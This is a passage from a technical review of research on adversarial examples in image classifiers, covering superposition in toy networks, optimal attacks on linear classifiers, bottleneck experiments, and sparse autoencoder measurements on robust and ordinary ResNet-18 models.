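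Li and colleagues did not use the mislabeled PGD images, but built CIFAR-10 training sets by matching activations to a robust or an ordinary network, as in the table above. On each set they trained one network with labels and three without, one each by contrastive learning (give similar outputs to altered copies of one image), masked image modeling (fill in hidden patches) and diffusion (remove added noise). They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from the original images. The lowest ratio across the four objectives was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. They concluded that brittle features are shortcuts tied to one objective and not "real" features.

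The conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. Images matched to an ordinary network still look like the random pictures they started from. A network trained on them without labels will mostly learn their visible content, which has nothing to do with the assigned labels. The linear classifier, which is also trained on these images, can then succeed only if the network happened to preserve the faint pattern. So the experiment shows that training without labels tends to discard the brittle patterns a labeled classifier would use, but not that those patterns carry no information.

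For dictionaries, though, the weaker conclusion is the one that matters. A dictionary can only contain features present in the model's activations, and a model trained without labels probably won't have a supervised classifier's brittle features, though it may well have its own. Li and colleagues also extracted brittle features from models trained on the three label-free objectives, and those didn't transfer to other objectives either. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between objectives, even when the architecture was the same. The comparison didn't include a caption-trained model. Captions often name the object in the picture, so CLIP could be closer to a labeled classifier than to DINOv2.

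Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on a robust training set. They used AutoAttack, a fixed battery of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 3.5% for the network trained with labels and 0.2% for the contrastive one. These figures are low partly because the attack was larger than the original, which had an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. An $\ell_\infty$ change of 4/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of 0.87. Under AutoAttack at the original budget, accuracy was 18.9%, close to the 21.9% reported in 2019. The original finding holds at that budget, but robust data alone gives only modest protection.

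### What a dictionary feature could be

Each account implies something different about a feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the differences show up in different tests.

| Kind of feature | Images that activate it most | Attack on the feature | Counterpart in an adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely brittle | Mostly one class | Reverses its link with the label | None |
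| Purely robust | Share a visible subject | Moves it little | Similar direction, similar stability |
| Meaningful core with a brittle fringe | Share a visible subject | Moves it a lot | Similar direction, much harder to move |

The purely brittle feature is the one implied by the fixed-label experiment. The top images for a feature that predicts "frog" well will mostly be frogs, whether it responds to the frog or to an invisible pattern that goes with frogs, so an annotator would call it a frog feature in either case. The small pieces described by Springer and colleagues are harder to classify. A feature for the texture of a dog's nose would have an accurate label, but it could behave like a purely brittle feature under attack and disappear in adversarial training.

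Allen-Zhu and Li would predict a core with a brittle fringe, and a sparse autoencoder is unlikely to separate the two. In the numerical example, the mixture contributes 0.0025 to a neuron's activation and the core contributes 0.2, so the mixture is roughly 1/6,400 of the squared signal. An autoencoder trained on clean images gains almost nothing by giving such a small term its own dictionary entry. The fringe would stay attached to the meaningful features or end up in the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves unexplained.

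Allen-Zhu and Li chose dictionary elements at right angles, so the fringe in their theory does not come from superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes vulnerability to interference between overlapping directions. Either cause could produce a similar fringe in a large network, where nobody knows the true features. In a toy network, the experimenter chooses the features and can measure directly how much their directions overlap.

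## Toy networks whose features are known

When an attack changes a dictionary feature in a real vision model, the model may rely on a brittle feature, or the autoencoder may have learned a poor copy of a stable one. Inspecting the dictionary cannot show which explanation is correct, because nobody has a list of the model's true features to compare it with. In a toy network, the experimenter can read the feature directions from the weights and needs no dictionary. But toy networks are tiny, and researchers choose their features in advance.

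### More features than dimensions

The standard toy network comes from Elhage and colleagues. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number counts as one feature. Every number is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

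Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and training minimizes the squared error between $x$ and $x'$.

If most inputs are active at once, the network stores $m$ features at right angles and leaves out the rest. If the inputs are sparse, it stores more than $m$, which the ReLU makes possible. When only feature $i$ is active, with value 1, the error on another feature $j$ is $\operatorname{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$. If the two directions point away from each other, the dot product is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and the overlap adds no error. The antipodal pair, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, is therefore the first arrangement to appear as sparsity rises. It fails only when both features are active together, which is rare. At higher sparsity, the network uses shapes like the pentagon described earlier, where some overlaps are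 positive and a negative bias has to suppress them.

These arrangements suit typical inputs, but an attacker can choose atypical ones. Row $i$ of $W^\top W$ lists how strongly each input affects the readout of feature $i$. Without superposition the row is $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and with superposition it looks like $(1, \varepsilon, -\varepsilon, \varepsilon, \dots)$. The attacker can then shift the readout by changing many unrelated inputs slightly, each in the direction given by the sign of its entry in the row. If the $\ell_2$ norm of the total change is limited, the most effective change is proportional to the row, and it shifts the readout by the limit times the row's $\ell_2$ norm.

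In the pentagon, the row is $(1, 0.31, -0.81, -0.81, 0.31)$, which has length 1.58. A budget of 0.1 shifts the readout by 0.158 instead of 0.1, and 60% of that shift comes from the other four features. More generally, if $n$ directions of length 1 spread evenly through $m$ dimensions, each row has squared length $n/m$. If we ignore the ReLU and the bias, the squared error an attacker can cause in one feature should grow in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

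Elhage and colleagues found that a toy network's vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They allowed attacks of up to a tenth of the average input length. Gradient descent had trouble finding good attacks on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time, where their gradient is zero. So the team calculated the best attack on each feature from its row of weights and kept whichever did the most damage. More training data might not reduce the vulnerability, since superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. The team was hesitant to say how much of this applies to real networks.

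Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work to networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on inputs of different sparsity, from every feature active to one in ten. Their attack added a little noise to the input, then took a single gradient step, with the perturbation limited to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension.

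Changing the sparsity changes the test inputs as well as the network, so this comparison isn't clean. Gorton and Lewis argue that any bias should run the other way, because sparser inputs leave more ReLUs at zero, where a small attack has no effect. Adversarial training provides a better check, since it changes the network while leaving the sparsity alone. They trained a second set of networks on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack. In one pair that they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. (Elhage and colleagues had also reduced superposition this way, but they needed attacks of 80% of the input's length to remove it completely.)

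However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap between features are easier to attack than others, even when the number of stored features is the same.

Around the sparsity where the networks arrange their features in antipodal pairs, vulnerability falls sharply before rising again, which Gorton and Lewis leave unexplained. The row for an antipodal feature is $(1, -1)$, with length 1.41, so the calculation above predicts a rise. The ReLU may partly explain the dip. If one feature of a pair has value 0.5, the other's output is −0.5 before the ReLU, and a small attack cannot raise it above zero, so only one of the two outputs is exposed. The choice of attack may also matter, because a single gradient step may miss the worst attack on antipodal pairs. When Gorton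 and Lewis repeated the experiment with the calculated attacks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability and features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99, which makes a sharp dip unlikely.

### The best attack on a linear classifier

Rebuilding a list of numbers is quite different from what an image classifier does. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first circulated in 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a toy task with classes. The input has one block of numbers for each of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest sum. The network is linear and has fewer hidden dimensions than classes:

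$$h = W_e\,x, \qquad z = W_d\,h.$$

The network predicts the class with the highest score in $z$ and is right more than 95% of the time. The experimenters can recalculate the correct label after any attack, so they don't count an attack that changes the correct label as an adversarial example.

Their Proposition 1 gives the best attack. Let $s$ be the true class, $t$ the class that the attacker wants, and $w_c$ the row of $W_d$ that computes the score of class $c$. The attacker has to raise the margin $z_t - z_s$. A change $\delta$ to the input raises it by

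$$(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta \;=\; g\cdot\delta, \qquad \text{where } g = W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g\cdot\delta$ is at most $\lVert g\rVert_2\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, and the two are equal only when $\delta$ points along $g$. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the best attack is therefore

$$\delta^\star = \epsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)}{\lVert W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)\rVert_2}.$$

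In the trained networks, all the inputs of class $c$ had nearly the same direction in the hidden layer, and that direction was close to $w_c$. The attacker should therefore change the inputs of class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_t - w_s)$. If the direction of a third class is perpendicular to both $w_s$ and $w_t$, the attack does not change its inputs.

Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions and one input per class. Classes 1 and 2 have directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so an attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along $w_2 - w_1 = (-1,1)$. If class 3 has direction $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)$, its share is

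$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)\cdot(-1,1) = 0,$$

and it takes no part in the attack. If class 3 instead has direction $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$, its share is

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)\cdot(-1,1) = -\sqrt2.$$

The attack is then proportional to $(-1, 1, -\sqrt2)$. Half of the gain in margin comes from lowering the evidence for class 3, and the same budget moves the margin 41% further than in the first arrangement.

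An attack in the other direction makes the error easier to see. In the second arrangement, the input $(0.5, 0.6, 0)$ has the correct label class 2. The network scores class 1 at 0.5 and class 2 at 0.6, so it is right. Adding 0.1 to the evidence for class 3 leaves the correct label unchanged, but it raises the class 1 score to 0.571 and lowers the class 2 score to 0.529, so the network predicts class 1.

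The first arrangement is also vulnerable. In an attack from class 1 to class 3, the shares of the three inputs are −0.29, 0.71 and 0.29, so the most efficient attack works mainly by adding evidence for class 2. Three directions in a plane must overlap somewhere, but their arrangement determines which classes' overlap an attacker can exploit, so the number of dimensions doesn't determine the attack.

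Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the attack directions PGD found. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0. In a linear network, $g$ is exactly the gradient of the margin, so any competent gradient attack will end up near it. The formula would also hold if all the class directions were at right angles, so the match confirms the algebra but can't by itself show that overlap causes the vulnerability. A version with a ReLU on the output gave almost the same figures. An attack that estimates gradients by trying small changes scored 0.86 and 0.79 on the two larger networks.

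The better evidence comes from removing the overlap. With as many hidden dimensions as classes, the networks learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When the number of hidden dimensions stayed fixed and the number of classes grew, accuracy under attack fell:

| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
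|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, accuracy is below 100% even though the attacks produced no adversarial examples, probably because accuracy also counts ordinary mistakes and changes that alter the correct class.

Adversarial examples are absent partly because of the task. A network with one clean direction per class calculates the correct sums, so whatever changes its answer also changes the right answer. The toy data contain no mislabeled examples and no faint patterns that predict the label, which rules out the other causes of vulnerability discussed earlier. Superposition alone can create adversarial examples, but because the task excludes those other causes, it can't show how much superposition matters elsewhere.

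The same networks suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions in the hidden layer together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. The experimenters varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to be active together. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbors were often active together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

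### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same structure in image classifiers. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, with a narrow layer of $m$ dimensions just before the class scores. The directions of the ten CIFAR-10 classes have to share a plane when $m=2$, but each class could have its own dimension when $m=10$.

For each successful attack, they calculated two lists with one entry per class. The first measures how strongly the pixel change $\delta$ pushes each class score, and the second is what the class directions alone predict:

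$$a_c = \nabla_x z_c\cdot\delta, \qquad r_c = w_c\cdot(w_t - w_s).$$

They measured the correlation between the two lists over all classes except the true class and the target, because the attack determines the entries for those two. In one example, the change that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the class directions predicted.

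| CIFAR-10 bottleneck | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of attack with prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 dimensions | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 dimensions | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 dimensions | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Some of the correlation in the tightest bottleneck, which is two-dimensional, comes from geometry alone. Because each score is the dot product of $w_c$ with the hidden activations, the correlation measures whether the attack moves those activations along $w_t - w_s$, and two dimensions leave few other directions. If the shift pointed in a random direction within the half of the plane that favors the target, and the class directions were evenly spread, the correlation would average about 0.64. The CIFAR-100 result is more convincing because the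 correlation was 0.61 in a 20-dimensional bottleneck, where the same rough calculation gives 0.18.

The last column fits poorly with superposition as a general explanation. As the overlap between classes fell to a fifth of its highest value, accuracy under a PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Relative to clean accuracy, it fell, since the attack overturned about 80% of correct answers in the tightest bottleneck and about 85% in the widest.

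Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to rule out the alternative explanation that a narrow layer makes a network generally fragile. Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, in step with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low. That argument works, but the same figures show that the network remains vulnerable when most of the overlap between class directions is gone.

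Superposition is therefore sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, as Stevinson and colleagues also say. Toy networks with nothing else wrong become vulnerable when their features overlap. But an attacker can also reverse a single diffuse linear feature with weights of mixed sign, which has no other feature to overlap with. Attackers use whichever weakness takes the smallest change. That change follows the overlaps between classes in the tight bottleneck, but mostly follows something else in the wide one.

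That something else could still be superposition in an earlier layer, because the bottleneck controls only the last step. The transformer's twelve layers before it may store many overlapping features whatever the value of $m$. Testing this would require knowing those features, a difficulty toy networks were meant to avoid.

Ordinary networks can also produce the predicted pattern without an explicit bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that the activations effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This shows that the attacks changed form, but not that more of them succeeded.

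### What adversarial training discards

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition but did not explain why. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that the network gives up its non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them, and so has fewer features to represent.

Elimadi tested this in the same toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, but before training multiplied the values of 30 "robust" features by 6.0 and those of 70 "non-robust" features by 0.2. After training, a feature counted as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01. At all four sparsity levels, from 0.78 to 0.90, the adversarially trained network had dropped all 70 non-robust features and no robust ones. At sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90, the ordinary network dropped none.

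The agreement is perfect, but the setup makes it hard to avoid. At a sparsity of 0.9, about three robust features are active at a time. The data code keeps only values above the sparsity level, so each active robust feature has a value between 5.4 and 6.0, and the average input has a length of about 9.4. The attack budget was a tenth of that length, or about 0.9. An active non-robust feature has a value of only about 0.19, so the attacker can change it by roughly five times its own size. About seven such features are active at once, with a combined length of about 0.5, so the attacker could erase all of them without using the whole budget. At a sparsity of 0.78, the budget is about 1.3 and the combined length is about 0.7.

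Size also determines how much a feature matters to the loss. Failing to rebuild a feature of size 6.0 adds 900 times as much squared error as failing to rebuild one of size 0.2. A network that must resist attacks can therefore drop the small features with very little increase in loss, so the experiment can't show whether they were dropped because they were brittle or because they were unimportant. A fairer test would give both groups the same weight in the loss, for example by dividing each error by the feature's typical size.

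The task is also reconstruction, as Elimadi acknowledges. There is no label to predict, so no feature can be non-robust in the exact sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The experiment does establish that adversarial training can remove features that an ordinary network would keep, rather than just rearranging them.

Elimadi also reports that dropped features interfere more than retained ones, but this result is hard to interpret. The formula uses $WW^\top$, a 20 by 20 matrix that compares hidden dimensions, while comparing the 100 features would require $W^\top W$. The calculation also normalizes the weights first, which leaves mostly noise for any feature whose weight vector is almost zero.

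An earlier experiment in the same paper used 100 features of equal size, with no robust or non-robust group. Networks still dropped more features under adversarial training than under ordinary training, so the extra dropping occurred without the distinct classes of feature to which Elimadi attributes it. Keeping some features became a net disadvantage because of how many others the network was storing, not because they differed from the rest in the data.

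### The pattern or the encoding

That result bears on a disagreement about where brittleness comes from. Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a property of a pattern in the data, so any network that relies on the pattern will be vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on how a network encodes a feature. The same feature can be robust in a network that encodes it at right angles to the directions that determine the answer, and brittle in one where it overlaps with them.

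The toy classifier shows that the way a network encodes features can be enough to make it vulnerable to attack. When the inputs are independent, evidence for class 3 is unrelated to whether class 1 or class 2 has the larger sum. But in the second three-class arrangement, changing that evidence switches the network's answer between those two classes, which no pattern in the data explains. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained on independent inputs, so these attacks resemble the "bugs" that Nakkiran constructed.

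The fixed-label experiment, however, is evidence that the attack exploited more than the overlaps particular to one network. Otherwise, a new network with different overlaps should have learned nothing useful from the attacked photographs. In a table of phenomena that superposition might explain, Gorton and Lewis propose that attacks combine many features that interfere with the target, and that these features are useful in their own right. They don't test this explanation.

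This can be only part of the explanation. The best attack on a feature includes some of the feature itself, which supplies 40% of the shift in the pentagon, so an attack toward "frog" might contain a little real evidence for frogs. But each photograph in the fixed-label set also contains a whole dog, or some other animal or object, paired with the wrong label. For a network to learn the right association from these photographs, the attack must have added a signal that outweighs any of the same signal already there. A pattern that a tiny change can outweigh is brittle in the data, regardless of what the network's directions look like.

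Both kinds of brittleness therefore probably exist, and the transfer results do little to distinguish them. Attacks transferred 98% of the time when neighboring classes tended to be active together. But evidence for one class may then carry some real information about its neighbors, so networks could share both a useful pattern and an arrangement of directions.

In a dictionary, brittle patterns and overlap between features need different remedies. If a feature tracks a brittle pattern, a perfect dictionary will correctly show that the pattern has changed. With overlap, the dictionary may show a large change in a feature that has barely moved. In the pentagon example, the attacker raises the target feature's true value by only 0.063, but the rise measured with a dot product is 0.158.

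A better decoder might avoid this error. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) emphasize that whether features can be recovered depends on the decoding method. When two sparse features share one dimension, a readout with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of an activation vector can recover features from far fewer dimensions than a single linear map needs. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder doesn't do this search. But even a full search assumes that the true input is sparse, and an attacker who nudges every feature at once breaks that assumption.

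### Whether trained networks use superposition

All of this assumes that trained networks store overlapping features. In late 2026, several researchers who study individual neurons questioned that assumption, mostly with evidence from language models. The best-known challenge is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis.

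InceptionV1, an early image classifier, supplied the standard examples of neurons that respond to unrelated things, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames its architecture. With architectural improvements that are now routine, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for kinds of car, but these neurons didn't respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. The report also quotes a skeptic, Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the post little more than a hunch.

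Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse and predictable enough to study directly. Lewis, a co-author, had argued a year earlier that superposition causes adversarial examples.

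*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a language model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This rate doesn't count unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes in different texts. For example, one neuron adds "John" in some texts for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in others for the author of the fourth Gospel. Superposition would also predict a low rate of simultaneous use, because it works only when unrelated features are rarely active together.

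*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token, or piece of text, to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction would then involve more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron had a clear meaning.

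Even if every neuron in a network responded to only one feature, features could still overlap elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in a transformer's neurons but something like it in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Sparse autoencoders for vision transformers usually reconstruct this vector. Shi and colleagues note that neurons can also respond to several features when all the feature directions are at right angles, because those directions don't line up with the neurons. Whether neurons respond to one feature or several is therefore weak evidence about whether feature directions overlap.

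Many image classifiers have more classes than dimensions in their last layer, so the class directions must overlap. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18, for example, reads 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions, which can't hold 1,000 directions at right angles. The late-2026 results make superposition a less secure assumption in the middle layers, where most dictionaries are trained, but they don't show that the neurons there are robust. As Cammarata notes, the percentage of neurons with a single function depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Weak activations matter for robustness because attacks work by adding up many weak effects. In the example based on Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the neurons would look clean because the dense mixture barely shows on ordinary images, yet a small perturbation could still change the network's answer.

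## Sparse autoencoders on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18

Toy networks show that overlapping features can make a network easy to attack, but not that real image classifiers have this problem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis therefore also studied ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, trained on ImageNet. Nobody knows how to raise or lower superposition directly in such a network, so they compared versions that differed in robustness and used sparse autoencoders to look for a difference in superposition.

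### The networks and their dictionaries

The four networks came from a public collection. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 5. A budget of 3 is enough to change every color value in a 224 by 224 color image by about 2 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and a budget of 5 is enough for about 3.3 steps.

A ResNet-18 processes an image in four stages, each of which outputs a grid of positions with a vector of activations at every position. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on the outputs of all four stages, with eight times as many dictionary features as activations. Some were ReLU autoencoders with an $\ell_1$ penalty, and others were TopK autoencoders with $K$ set to 8, 16 or 32. Before training them, Gorton and Lewis standardized the activations using each network's own mean and standard deviation, so that a network would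 not have a larger error just because its activations were larger.

The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which is probably a slip in the text, because those are the widths of a ResNet-50. The stages of a standard ResNet-18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Stevinson and colleagues also give the final width as 512 for a ResNet-18 and 2,048 for a ResNet-50. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between ordinary and robust networks, but it leaves unclear whether the last dictionary has 4,096 or 16,384 features.

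### What a lower reconstruction error means

At each value of $K$, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition. They argue that a network with more superposition has more features for the dictionary to cover, and more of them are active on any one image. The features also overlap more, so the autoencoder must either falsely detect some that are absent or miss some that are weak. The only alternative they see is that adversarial training lowers the error in some way other than by reducing superposition, and they have no hypothesis for how it would.

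One plausible explanation is that robust activations vary in fewer directions. Suppose a network's activations vary equally along 100 directions at right angles, with one feature per direction and therefore no superposition. A code that keeps 32 of the directions leaves at most 68% of the variance unexplained. If adversarial training reduces the 100 directions to 50, the same code leaves at most 36%. The error falls a great deal even though neither network had any superposition.

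Both changes appear together in a language model, GPT-2 Small. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued its training with and without attacks on its token embeddings. Autoencoders of the same size and sparsity reconstructed the robust version's activations with 2.65% less error, and the difference held across three random seeds. Elimadi also measured, without an autoencoder, how quickly the variance of the activations falls off from the largest direction to the smallest, and found that it fell off faster in the robust models. Elimadi takes this as confirmation that the lower error is not an artifact of autoencoder training. That is a fair reading, but the explanation based on fewer directions also predicts the faster falloff.

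Fewer directions could mean more interference. Stevinson and colleagues found that when heavier weight decay reduced the effective dimensions of their transformers, attacks followed the overlaps between classes more closely. They also trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. Cutting that layer from ten dimensions to two raised the average overlap between classes from 0.12 to 0.60, while clean accuracy only fell from 97.2% to 94.5%. Superposition depends on the number of features per dimension. If adversarial training cut a layer from 1,000 features in 500 effective dimensions to 600 features in 200, the ratio would rise from 2 to 3, even though the activations might be easier to reconstruct. Neither count is available for the ImageNet networks.

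A single dominant direction can also distort the error. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder that reconstructs the largest component of the activations accurately can have a low total error while reconstructing the rest badly. Standardizing the activations removes differences in scale, but it doesn't necessarily remove a direction that many channels share. Reporting the error separately for the largest component and the remainder would show whether a dominant direction distorted the error in the robust ResNets.

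The proxy could even rank the toy networks from the same paper in the wrong order. Sparser inputs increase superposition in these networks, but they also have fewer features active at once, which makes them easier for a TopK autoencoder. When every input is active, the network stores about 20 features in its 20 dimensions, all active at once, so a code with $K=8$ covers fewer than half. When one input in ten is active, the network stores more features, but only about ten or fewer are active on a typical input, and the same code covers most of them. Interference adds error in the second case, so it isn't obvious which network would have the larger error. Gorton and Lewis knew the amount of superposition in their toy networks, so they could have tested this by training autoencoders on them, but they don't report doing so.

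The lower error seems reliable, but it is weak evidence of less superposition because adversarial training changes other properties of the activations that also affect the error.

### More active features under attack

If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features that are inactive on the clean image. Gorton and Lewis tested this by counting active features on clean images, images attacked with the single-step FGSM, and images attacked with PGD, using 100,000 images per condition. The averages also include conv1, the convolution before the four stages.

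| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.12 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.28 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.23 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.39 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.79 |

A bug in the plotting code made the difference between clean and attacked images look larger in the first version of the paper. Gorton and Lewis corrected it on September 15, 2025. They still describe the FGSM increase as about 1.3 times at conv1 and similar through the next three stages, but their averages are 1.29 in stage 1, 1.10 in stage 2 and 1.03 in stage 3.

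Most images show the jump in the last stage, not just a few extreme ones. The average counts for clean images and images attacked with PGD differ by 225, while the reported standard errors imply that counts typically vary by about 21 among clean images and about 36 among attacked ones. The two sets of counts should therefore hardly overlap.

These figures can't be the number of features active at each position in a TopK autoencoder, because that number never exceeds $K$, which was at most 32. A TopK dictionary could give a varying count only if the experimenter counted the distinct features active anywhere in the image. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) reports that a video model's dictionary had 32 active features per token but between 1,153 and 1,591 distinct features per clip, depending on the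 stage of training.

That kind of count is unlikely here, because stage 1 of a ResNet-18 has 3,136 positions for a standard image and nearly all of them would have to share the same 33 features. The figures probably come from the ReLU autoencoders, although Gorton and Lewis don't say so. They also don't say which of the four networks they attacked or what the attack budget was.

A ReLU count includes every feature above zero, however weak, so most of the 225 extra features could be only weakly active. The count can also rise just because the activations get larger. Suppose a feature becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and a clean image gives it an input of 0.6. If an attack doubles the length of the activation vector without changing its direction, the input becomes 1.2 and the feature switches on. PGD might have this effect in the last stage, where larger activations can produce a more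 confident wrong answer. Rescaling the attacked activations to their clean length before counting would keep this change in length from affecting the count.

The FGSM column is a partial control. FGSM raises the number of active features more than PGD at conv1 but hardly at all in stage 4, so the late increase under PGD seems to depend on its repeated gradient steps and isn't a general response to altered pixels. Gorton and Lewis don't report how often either attack succeeded, but FGSM often fools ordinary networks. If it did so here, the network gave wrong answers with only about two extra features active in the last stage, so an attack can succeed without a large rise in the count.

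Even a large rise in the feature count wouldn't show that superposition caused it. In the theory of Allen-Zhu and Li, attacks also change thousands of features slightly, which could raise the count even though the dictionary elements are at right angles. A more informative experiment would run the same attack on the ordinary and robust networks and compare the increases. If adversarial training removes interference, the robust networks should have far fewer extra features for perturbations of the same size.

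The count also doesn't show what the extra features respond to. They could be recognizable features of the class the attacked network now predicts, such as fur in a picture of a truck. They could also be unrelated features, or dictionary entries with no clear meaning even on clean images. In the last case, the autoencoder may have failed on an unfamiliar input. If the last stage has 512 dimensions, a code with 351 active features is no longer a sparse description of it.

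### A second ResNet-18 with the opposite trend

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition differently and found that adversarial training can increase it. They ignore reconstruction error and look at how evenly a layer spreads its activity over the dictionary. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation over a set of images, the number of effective features is

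$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$. If one of them accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, $F$ is only 1.18. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. Unlike the error proxy, this measure was tested on networks where the answer was known. On 100 toy networks, each with 20 features and 5 neurons, the values it gave from autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values calculated from the networks' own weights.

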